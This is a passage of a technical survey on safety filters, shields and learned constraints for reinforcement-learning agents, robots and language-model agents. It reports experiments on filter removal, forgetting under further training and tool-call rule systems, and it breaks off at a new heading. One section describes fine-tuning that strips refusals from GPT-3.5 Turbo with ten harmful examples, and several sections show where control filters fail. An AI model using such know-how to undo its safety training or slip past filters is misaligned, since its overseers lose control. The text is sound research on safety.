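Here $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. On the new task, the program rejects actions whose estimate is above a threshold. If it finds no action below the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

The agents first practised where failures did no harm and then learned a target task, all in simulation. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot that had practised without a critic fell roughly three times as often. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. A robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it one and a half times as far. It dropped the cube less often than with any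 other method, but it performed worse than an unconstrained agent because the critic was too cautious.

In another test, Srinivasan and colleagues raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25% and found that the method still worked. This is some evidence that a critic can remain effective when the dynamics change, but the change was modest, and a wet road would lower friction rather than raise it.

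The safety proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact and that its training data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. A new task easily violates the second assumption. The proof also assumes that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has an action that avoids failure at the next step, which rules out situations such as a car that hasn't hit a wall yet but can no longer stop in time.

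A safety critic also doesn't fully meet the condition for reuse, because its estimates depend on how the agent behaved during practice. It may rate a fast approach to a corner as safe because the old policy always slowed down next, but a policy for the new task might speed up. Discounting weakens the check further. With the default settings, $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$ and a threshold of 0.1, a fall that is certain to happen seven steps ahead counts as only $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, so the program permits the action.

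Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, used a second network, the "instinct", that can partly or fully take over from the task policy. It receives the agent's observation and the proposed action $a^P$, and outputs its own action $a^I$ and a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The agent then executes

$$a = m\, a^P + (1-m)\, a^I.$$

The researchers used a modified version of Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. They first trained a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. They then froze this policy, added 24 hazard zones, and trained the instinct to keep the agent out of them. The instinct's reward was higher when the agent made progress with little intervention, and a collision turned this reward into a penalty.

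Grbic and Risi then combined the finished instinct with untrained policies for two other tasks, pressing the correct one of four buttons and pushing a box to a goal. Over ten training runs on the button task, each about 64,500 episodes long, the median was 608 collisions per run, or roughly one per hundred episodes. Agents without an instinct collided far more often, even if they had practised on the first task. Agents with an instinct earned similar rewards, but they moved more slowly and sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked the way.

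These are close to ideal conditions for reuse, because the agent's body, the type of hazard and the hazard sensors all stayed the same. Training also penalised the new policies for collisions, so they may have learned part of the later avoidance themselves. Grbic and Risi measured a large reduction in collisions, but their method provides no guarantees.

A third approach, from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), is to store each catastrophic action in a table with the state in which it happened, and block the agent from repeating that action in that state. The table contains no goals, so it applies to any task in the same world. In one test, an agent had to learn to reach three different goals in a grid with randomly placed lava. It learned the best policy after 30,000 steps on average with the table, but learned not to move with every other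 method tested. In a separate test, ten agents that shared one table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

This method guarantees that no agent will repeat a recorded mistake. But an agent has to make each mistake once, and the table doesn't generalise from one patch of lava to the next. The method also requires discrete states and reliable information about which action caused the accident. When a car hits a wall, the cause may be a failure to brake several seconds earlier.

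### Changing the rule while the agent runs

A new task may come with a new rule. For a small grid world, engineers can compute a new shield in seconds, with a proof that it enforces the new rule. This is much harder for a robot that relies on cameras, because nobody can write the forbidden states as a formula over pixels.

Recent filters for such robots use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change them. Engineers train the filter on the model's predictions, so it can learn about accidents without causing any. Until recently, each of these filters enforced a single rule.

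*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the rule with a picture of what must not happen, such as sweets lying in a certain part of a table. During training, the program repeatedly picks a random image from the world model's data and treats it as the forbidden outcome, so the filter learns a value $V(z; z_c)$ for many possible rules at once. Here $z$ encodes the current situation and $z_c$ the forbidden image. The value estimates how different the situation can be kept from the forbidden image. If a proposed action would lower this value below a threshold, the filter takes over.

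The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular area. Across 50 forbidden areas, the adjustable filter distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94.2% (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states). A filter trained for one fixed area reached 96.5%, so making the rule adjustable reduced accuracy only slightly. The adjustable filter's fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting positions tested, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter's. However, the car could have stayed safe from all of those positions, so both filters were unreliable by the standards of a hard rule.

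On a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden area. With the filter on, the objects were too close to that area less than 2% of the time.

The only guarantee is that, with the setting used on the arm, the program recognises on average at least 90% of the situations that the user would count as similar to the forbidden picture. This doesn't cover the harder prediction of whether the robot can still avoid such a situation. The method also assumes that the picture comes from the world model's training data. A user could therefore move a forbidden area around a familiar table, but could not rely on the filter to work from a picture of an unfamiliar hazard.

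Many rules are awkward to express as pictures. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter that takes written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". They tested it on a simulated robot arm whose controller did not use these instructions. They measured the distance to an obstacle from the whole arm and anything it was holding, including tools and loads. The table gives results for 50 scenes per task. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

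| Task | Filter | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | None | 76% | 100% |
| Placing a block | Using camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Placing a block | Using exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Wiping a table | None | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping a table | Using camera images | 72% | 6% |
| Wiping a table | Using exact positions | 48% | 9% |

The filter prevented some collisions but greatly reduced task success. Even with exact positions, the robot collided in almost half the scenes, so poor vision cannot be the only cause of the collisions.

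Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether the filter enforced the stated rule or simply kept the arm away from everything. They steered the arm towards a forbidden object and, in separate runs, towards an allowed one. In the block-placing task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the allowed one in 74%. With objects that were not used in the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%. The gap had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter barely distinguished new forbidden objects from new allowed ones.

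Reuse worked better when the rule named the next coloured block to pick up. With two unfamiliar colours, the robot followed the order in 82% of three-block runs, about the same as before. With four blocks, the figure fell from 64% to 44%. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter guarantees nothing and handles only the types of rule it was trained on.

The researchers had also hoped to use vision-language models to judge whether a robot had broken a written rule, so that nobody would have to program each rule. Of the eleven models they tested on 500 images, the most accurate recognised 95% of the harmless situations but only 56% of the violations. To train the filter, they therefore used exact distances from the simulator, which would not be available in a hospital.

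### Treating the unfamiliar as forbidden

Nobody can list every hazard in advance, but a filter may be able to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. This matters especially for filters trained on a world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model that had no data about a forbidden area. The model predicted that a car driving into the area would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the area as harmless.

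UNISafe trains several networks to predict the same next state. It counts a step as a failure if the networks disagree strongly, so the filter learns to avoid such steps as well as known accidents. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the stack. The results below come from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
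|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened much more often and left more attempts unfinished. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 failed games of Jenga on a real robot, the tower also collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

The statistical guarantee limits only false alarms, so the program will rarely treat a familiar step as unfamiliar. It does not limit how many unfamiliar steps the program misses, because nobody can supply representative examples of them. Seo and colleagues say that they do not guarantee zero failures. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation and that no unknown disturbances occur.

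A filter like this can hinder a new task, which may require the robot to enter unfamiliar states. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) loosen the filter as the agent gains experience. They train a model on initial data, then a filter that avoids both failures and regions where the model is uncertain, and then a task policy behind that filter. The policy collects new data, which expands the region where the model is certain, and the cycle repeats. In two simulated tasks, this reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. Eisele and colleagues note that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate in the regions where it is certain.

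The filter can also respond to errors as they occur. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are larger, the filter uses a wider range of possible states and bases its decisions on the most dangerous state in that range. This makes the filter more cautious in a changed environment, though only after the model has made some errors.

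A filter can handle new surroundings more easily when it gets accurate information about them. *SAFTER* (2026) trains a navigation policy together with a filter that checks whether a fixed backup manoeuvre could still bring the robot to safety. The paper reports that the policy and filter still navigated well, in simulation and on a real robot, when obstacles were arranged differently from those in the training maps.

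### Adapting to changed dynamics

A filter designed always to treat the road as wet intervenes earlier than it needs to on a dry one. An adaptive filter estimates how slippery the road is and intervenes early only when necessary.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes unknown quantities in the safety proof. The shield starts with wide bounds on these quantities and becomes less restrictive as observations narrow them. For the car, it might start with a braking strength between 2.5 and 5 m/s² and require a stopping distance of 20 m. If measurements showed that the braking strength was at least 4 m/s², it could reduce this distance to 12.5 m. One shield can thus serve any agent across a family of environments, provided the real environment is in that family.

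*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) offers a weaker assurance. Its shield uses a learned model to infer the hidden dynamics. In simulations with dynamics outside the training range, the shield led to fewer violations than other methods. The theory bounds the average rate of violations, so individual violations can still occur.

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give the filter a large collection of possible models, each with different values for quantities such as wind, load or tyre grip. At every step, the program works as follows:

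1. It checks how well each model would have predicted the last few movements.
2. It keeps the best model and any others whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best.
3. It finds the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the control barrier condition under every model it has kept.

The filter relies on the best-fitting model alone when the tolerance is zero, and guards against every model in the collection when the tolerance is very large.

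In the main test, a simulated drone carried an unknown load through five gates while the wind repeatedly reversed. AL-Sunni and colleagues tested each filter from the same 26 starting positions. The collection contained 11,341 models.

| Filter | No collision | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collection of models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
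| Three other adaptive filters | 62–88% | 92–100% | 62–88% |
| Fixed worst-case assumptions | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or load | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed model failed badly, as the wet-road example would suggest. The result for the worst-case filter is less informative, because that filter adjusted only the drone's total thrust, while the adaptive ones could also tilt the drone. The worst-case filter avoided collisions by climbing out of the test area. The other adaptive filters had no explicit way to represent the load. Before each of their collisions, the program found no permitted action and executed the original command unfiltered, so a better fallback might have prevented some of these crashes.

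When a fan blew a real drone towards an obstacle, the drone broke the distance limit in six of eight flights with the fixed-model filter and in none with the adaptive one. AL-Sunni and colleagues also tested a small race car, with a fixed model they had derived from driving on rubber tyres. On slippery plastic tyres, the car completed six laps with the adaptive model and crashed with the fixed one. However, it also crashed with the fixed model on rubber tyres, so the change of tyres cannot fully explain the crash on plastic ones.

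The system has been proven to stay safe under four conditions. These include that the collection always contains a model that does not overestimate safety, that the filter keeps this model, and that a permitted action exists. The tolerance was chosen by experiment, so nothing ensures that the filter keeps this model in practice. For example, a car driving at constant speed reveals little about its braking strength. All the models then fit about equally well, and a filter that relies on the best fit might pick one that assumes a dry road.

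The fourth condition is that the change in dynamics must not make a safe situation unsafe. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the car is safe on a dry road. If a wet patch starts there, the car needs 20 m to stop. Even if the filter detects the change instantly and brakes fully, the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s. To prevent this, the filter would have had to account for a possible wet patch while the car was still on dry road.

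## Does a learned constraint survive removal of the device or further training?

When 20 robots share a room, a safety filter has to check every pair for collisions. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that such a filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's state and proposed action. The policy alone took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. An owner would therefore like to train the robots with the filter and then switch it off. Owners can also lose a filter by accident, for example when a sensor breaks or somebody copies the policy to a machine without one. In either case, compliance then depends on what the policy has learned.

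### What a policy learns behind a filter

Suppose a new hospital robot learns behind a filter that turns every attempt at the corridor into the detour, and the program stores the proposed action. Both proposals lead to the same trip, so both are worth 34, and the robot settles on one by chance. If it settles on the corridor, it will enter the corridor on every trip once the hospital removes the filter. If it settles on the detour, it will keep obeying the ban without the filter as long as it does no more learning. If it starts learning again, it will find that the corridor route is worth 40 the first time it tries it.

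Action aliasing causes the same problem for the car approaching a wall. With the filter in place, a policy that never brakes receives the same reward as one that brakes correctly.

Gadipudi and colleagues point out a second gap. A filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy has no experience of the situations it gets into once the filter is gone. They trained agents behind a filter using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns action values. When they tested the agents without the filter, the agents collided in 98% of episodes.

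Alshiekh and colleagues warned of this in 2017. They considered two ways to learn from a corrected action. In the first, the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed. An optimal policy can then include unsafe proposals, so the shield has to stay on after training. The second penalises the agent for the proposal. With a penalty of 1 per correction, the corridor is worth 33 and the detour 34, so the robot has a reason to propose the detour. Alshiekh and colleagues still want the shield to stay on, because the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions. The robot learns from a limited number of attempts and may never have tried the corridor from some starting points.

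### Experiments that switch the filter off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of this kind in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents and tested each one 100 times with a filter and 100 times without. In the main task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at docking.

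The table shows how agents trained with PPO performed without a filter in the two-dimensional version of the task. It gives the average number of time steps per episode above the speed limit and the share of episodes in which the craft docked. Both filters switched to a backup controller. One used a safety boundary defined in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the craft safe.

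| Training | Boundary defined in advance: violations / docked | Boundary simulated: violations / docked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 132.1 / 47% | 143.9 / 27% |
| No filter, violations penalised | 1.1 / 68% | 1.0 / 93% |
| Filter, no penalty | 154.9 / 83% | 147.8 / 34% |
| Filter, corrections penalised | 1.2 / 89% | 147.6 / 46% |

Agents trained with a filter but no penalty broke the speed limit about as often as agents trained without the limit. With the simulated boundary, the filter-trained agents docked in 92% of episodes while the filter was on and in 34% after it was removed.

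Hamilton and colleagues tested PPO agents on eight combinations of filter and docking task. Penalising corrections worked in four, where agents averaged between 1 and 6 violations, but did nothing in the other four, where they averaged between 78 and 156. Agents trained without a filter and penalised for actual violations averaged about 1 in all eight.

The penalty's small size may be part of the reason. Agents lost 0.001 points for each correction, but at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In the column where the penalty failed, the filter corrected the agents about 108 times per episode, for a total penalty of roughly 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for docking. But the same small penalty worked with other filters, so its size can't be the whole explanation. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work. They also found that whether agents came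 to depend on the filter varied with the random seed.

In the simpler task of balancing a pendulum, PPO agents trained with a filter but no penalty did equally well after the filter was removed. The ordinary reward already favoured keeping the pendulum upright, so the trained agents never triggered the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also removed the filter from their simulated drones. The controller that had scored best with the filter, with a penalty weight of 1, fell from 214.1 points to 31.2. With a weight of 10, the average score was 210.7 both with and without the filter, about 3 points below the best filtered score. All the controllers still broke the position limits at times, though less often with higher penalties. The researchers advise against removing the filter.

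Several other groups intend the filter to stay in place after training. Wu and colleagues call it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of the task policy's reward. A robot that never stops proposing the forbidden corridor can even be optimal in the sense defined by Oh and colleagues, whose theorem also assumes that the filter stays on.

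An owner could also phase the filter out during training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of its actions. The agent would then commit some of the violations the filter was meant to prevent.

### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid those violations by having the filter teach the policy. Their method has two parts:

1. The agents learn values only for actions that they actually carried out. The policy imitates these actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. It therefore never learns to rely on proposals that the filter would have corrected.
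2. The program invents situations in which robots are about to hit each other, an obstacle or a wall. It asks the filter for a safe action in each of them and trains the policy to copy the answer. No robot has to get into these situations.

The trained robots, which sensed only their surroundings and had no filter, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes and reached their goals in 93% to 100% of cases. The earlier method by Yang and colleagues, which trains with a filter and a penalty, led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes in the same scenes. A policy trained with three robots also worked in larger teams, with no collisions in teams of up to eight. The researchers also flew up to five real Crazyflie drones without a filter.

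The robots had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, but a true collision rate of 1 in 600 would produce that result about 5% of the time. When the robots received information about the whole scene instead of only their surroundings, they collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much imitation error the policy can afford. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle minus a safety buffer $\rho$, and let $\nu$ be the speed by which the robot exceeds the approach speed that the barrier condition allows. For robots that control their velocity directly and start outside the buffer, if $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then

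$$h \ge -\bar\nu/\alpha \quad \text{at all times,}$$

where $\alpha$ is the constant in the barrier condition. The robot therefore cannot hit anything as long as $\bar\nu < \alpha\rho$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a buffer of 10 cm, it may approach up to 0.2 m/s too fast. Small errors don't add up over time, because the closer the robot gets, the more slowly the condition lets it approach.

But training measures the error only in situations the program generated. Gadipudi and colleagues can derive a limit on the probability of a collision from this error only by assuming that these situations cover the ones the robots later meet. The policy has to generalise from examples, whereas a filter computes its correction anew in each situation.

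*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* applies a similar idea to a simulated racing car that learns by imitating demonstrations. After each training step towards the demonstrations, several more steps move the car's actions towards those a filter would permit. Without a filter at run time, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 15% to 1%, and lap times matched those of unconstrained imitation. Adding a penalty to the training objective left about six times as many violations, even at its best setting. The paper proves compliance only for situations in the training data and under conditions that the racing task doesn't meet.

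### How training on a new task erases a rule

Suppose the robot has learned the ban so well that the hospital no longer needs a filter. The manufacturer then trains it to collect laundry on a floor without operating theatres. The ban hasn't changed, and the new training never involves the corridor.

A very small policy is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the robot take a short cut whenever its score is positive:

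$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ is the number of steps saved, and $x_2$ is 1 if the route passes the theatres and 0 otherwise. After the first training, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -8$. The corridor saves 6 steps, so its score is $6 - 8 = -2$ and the robot stays out.

Training on laundry rounds, which reward speed more strongly, raises $w_1$ to 1.5. The other weight, $w_2$, stays at −8 because an update changes it only in proportion to $x_2$, which is always 0 on the laundry floor. When the robot returns to the corridor, the score is now $9 - 8 = 1$, so it goes in. The penalty it learned for theatres is unchanged, but its stronger preference for short cuts now outweighs that penalty.

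This happens because both tasks share $w_1$. If the robot stored a separate value for each location, laundry training would not change the corridor's value. In a neural network, most situations share most of the weights, so further training can also change the weights that encode the ban. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) counters this by making it costly to change weights that mattered before:

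$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the training loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the old policy's choices depended on that weight. In the example, this would hold $w_1$ closer to 1, so the robot would keep following the ban but adapt less to the laundry rounds.

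Another remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. A learned filter can forget too, so Zhang and colleagues keep earlier unsafe and borderline steps in their filter's training data as the task policy changes.

### Violations at each change of task

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether existing algorithms remember a rule across a series of changes. A simulated robot arm learned to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. A coffee mug stood in the arm's way throughout, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees. Two other tests changed the robot's body but not its task: a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained legs.

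The table compares five of the eight methods. Each cost is the total per visit to a task, averaged over five training runs. Costs can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Cost, two-legged runner | Cost, four-legged runner | Cost, arm | Arm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO, limits expected cost | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
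| CPPO-PID, adjusts a penalty | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

EWC alone did not reduce violations much, because it can preserve only what the agent has learned, and plain PPO had never learned the rule. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and it had the lowest costs for both runners. Its low cost for the arm is weaker evidence of safety, because an arm that rarely completes its task has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The arm's costs also varied so much that the standard deviation was larger than the average for most methods.

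Coursey and colleagues also tried giving less protection to weights that had contributed to violations, hoping the agent would forget its unsafe habits first. Costs stayed close to those of PPO with EWC.

The clearest sign of forgetting came when the arm changed tasks. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Inexperience could explain the first jump, since the arm had never reached past the mug towards a button, but by the second it had already done the task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its constraint when the reward changes. Safe EWC showed no such jumps, though the same reservation about its low success rate applies.

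CPO received the cost signal during every task, so it could relearn the rule after each jump. A manufacturer that trains the hospital's robot for laundry would probably not include the hospital's ban, so that training would not restore the rule if the robot lost it.

An earlier study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), found that CPO, an algorithm designed for safety, forgets more than PPO with EWC, as measured by performance on earlier tasks. Designing an algorithm for safety therefore doesn't necessarily help it retain what it has learned.

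### Refusals after fine-tuning

Language models have the same problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but customers often fine-tune them (train them further) on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, but less. Mixing examples of refusals into the new data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

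*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) suggests that further training can easily undo safety training because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, such as "I cannot help with that". The paper proposes limiting how far fine-tuning can change those words, and finds that refusals then last better. Like EWC, this method protects the part of the policy that carries the rule, but it works only if whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to use it.

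### When the world changes and when the policy changes

An external filter fails when its model doesn't match the world, as happens to the braking filter on a wet road, whichever policy is driving. A learned rule can also become outdated. If the hospital moves its theatres, a robot that has learned the ban will keep avoiding the old corridor, just as a filter with an outdated map would. But a learned rule can fail even when nothing outside the robot has changed, because an update made for laundry rounds can also change what the robot does at the corridor.

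The two failures are also detected differently. Engineers can check the filter's model against measurements and find, for instance, that a car that should brake at 5 m/s² manages only 4. A neural network has no single number for "stay out of the corridor" to check after an update, so the owner has to test the new policy in situations where the constraint matters. The filter has to be off during these tests, because a working filter would hide any loss of the learned constraint, so they are best run in a simulator.

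Having both a filter and a learned rule helps if they fail independently. With the filter that misses 1% of attempts to enter the corridor, a robot that tries on every trip gets in about once in 100 trips. If the robot has learned the rule and tries on only 2% of trips, it gets in about once in 5,000. Training behind a filter without any penalty doesn't teach the agent the rule. When Hamilton and colleagues switched off the filter for agents trained that way in the two-dimensional docking task, the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit for most of the flight.

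## Do external constraints work on language-model agents and general-purpose robots?

Unlike the docking spacecraft, which had one task, a general-purpose agent gets a new task with almost every request. A hospital's language-model assistant may have to reschedule a scan, pay an invoice and write to a patient within the same hour, and a general-purpose robot may clear a table and then sort syringes. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, but an owner cannot retrain them before every request, with or without a filter in place. An added constraint therefore has to work with a frozen policy on tasks nobody listed in advance.

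The parts of a filter have counterparts in both kinds of agent.

| | Language-model agent | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | A tool call, such as a payment or a command to delete a file | A motor command, such as a small movement of the gripper |
| Filter | A rule engine or a permission system | A geometric safety layer |
| What the filter checks | The call's arguments, and sometimes earlier calls | The positions of the gripper and the obstacles |
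| Usual correction | Refuse the call or ask a person | Change the movement slightly, or stop |

### Working out what a robot must not hit

A control barrier function needs the position and shape of each obstacle as numbers, which a vision-language-action model does not supply. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, get these numbers from a separate perception program. Their safety layer, AEGIS, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works as follows:

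1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image of the scene. It names the one object most likely to get in the way, for example a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras give the distance to each pixel, which turns the object into a cloud of points in space. The program discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.
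4. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. At every step, the filter picks the movement closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for the two ellipsoids.

The first step needs the instruction because the robot has to touch some of the objects. If somebody asks it to pick up a bowl, a filter that treats the bowl as an obstacle would make the task impossible.

Hu and colleagues tested the layer on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with an obstacle next to the target or in the arm's path. $\pi_{0.5}$, a leading vision-language-action model, controlled the robot for 1,600 episodes.

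| Group of tasks | No collision: without / with the layer | Task completed: without / with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% / 68.0% | 59.3% / 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% / 76.5% | 60.0% / 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% / 71.3% | 57.5% / 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% / 59.8% | 54.3% / 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% / 68.9% | 57.8% / 67.5% |

The layer quadrupled the share of episodes without a collision, and the correction took only 0.36 milliseconds per step. The robot also completed more tasks on average, because an obstacle knocked over in a collision can cover the object the robot is looking for.

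The robot still collided in almost a third of the episodes. The proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle assumes that the program picks the right object and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the object and the gripper. Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. Sometimes the program chose the wrong object or got its position wrong, and sometimes it discarded so many points that the ellipsoid was too small. The layer also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, so the robot could hit something with its elbow.

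On the long tasks, the filter lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. The filter can push the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then fail to resume the task. Hu and colleagues observed this problem, which *Intervention-Robust VLA* also describes.

### Finding a way back to the task

If the obstacle lies straight ahead, the closest safe movement may leave the arm hovering in front of it. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, add a detour. The model plans several movements at a time, so their program can check whether the planned path runs through the obstacle. If it does, the program compares a route on the left with one on the right. Each has a point where the arm leaves its path, a point where it has passed the obstacle, and a point where it rejoins the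 path. The filter then solves

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \|\hat a - a^{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat a - a^{\text{route}}\|^2,$$

where $a^{\text{route}}$ is a movement towards the next of these points. The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so the detour only affects which of the permitted movements the filter prefers.

They compared the new filter with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO and also counted how often the robot completed its task without any collision. It did so in 47.2% of episodes under AEGIS and 49.7% under the version with detours. The difference is about eight episodes out of 320, which chance could easily produce. The rate rose from 41.3% to 55.0% on the Object tasks but fell from 73.8% to 67.5% on the Goal tasks. The diagnosis is plausible, but these results are weak evidence that detours fix the problem. With either filter, the robot failed its task or hit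 something about half the time.

### Obstacles that move

A vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so filters of this kind usually identify the obstacle once, at the start. If someone then moves a cup, the filter keeps the robot away from the cup's old position instead of its new one.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, avoid the slow model by reading the robot's target from the policy. Components of the network called attention heads determine which parts of the image influence the next movement. One head in $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly attends to the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. A fast tracker updates the objects' positions at each step. If the head's attention is not clearly concentrated on one object, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

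They extended SafeLIBERO with obstacles that move into the robot arm's path. The table averages the results over the four task groups. The simulator supplied the obstacle's true starting position to the filter that observes the scene only once.

| Filter | Collisions: fixed / moving obstacles | Completed without a collision: fixed / moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% / 76.3% | 15.8% / 21.4% |
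| Locates the obstacle once | 20.8% / 70.8% | 59.4% / 25.5% |
| KNOWS, updates every step | 27.4% / 26.9% | 56.8% / 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, the filter that observed the scene only once was hardly better than no filter. KNOWS prevented most collisions, and the robot completed about as many tasks as it did without a filter. KNOWS took 49 milliseconds to run on powerful hardware, just within the 50 milliseconds between movements. Like AEGIS, it protects only the gripper. If it finds no safe movement, it stops the arm, which does little to prevent a collision when the obstacle is still approaching.

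This design can prevent accidental collisions but not deliberate contact. If a hospital forbids its robot to touch scalpels and the robot reaches for one, the filter will classify the scalpel as the target and allow the contact. The filter also needs access to the network's internal signals, and a different model would probably require a new search for a suitable head.

### A rule language for tool calls

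Tool calls are easier to check than movements because they arrive as text with named arguments. *Agentao* (2026) describes a permission system as a function that decides whether to allow each proposed call, deny it, or ask somebody. According to *ActPlane* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can check calls by matching them against fixed patterns.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for more detailed rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but the agent could pick another Bob. This rule guards against the mistake:

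```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a transfer that the agent is about to make. It can also be a change in the surroundings, such as rain for a self-driving car, or the end of the task. The check lists conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply. The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule applies when the recipient is not a family member.

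The last part sets how the program enforces the rule. The program can end the task, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and have it plan again. Wang and colleagues connected the system to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, without changing the model, by intercepting the model's decisions before they are executed.

Somebody has to write the rules and a short program that checks each condition. For `is_to_family_member`, that program might look up the recipient in a list. In the main tests, the researchers wrote both by hand from descriptions of known risks.

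### What AgentSpec blocked

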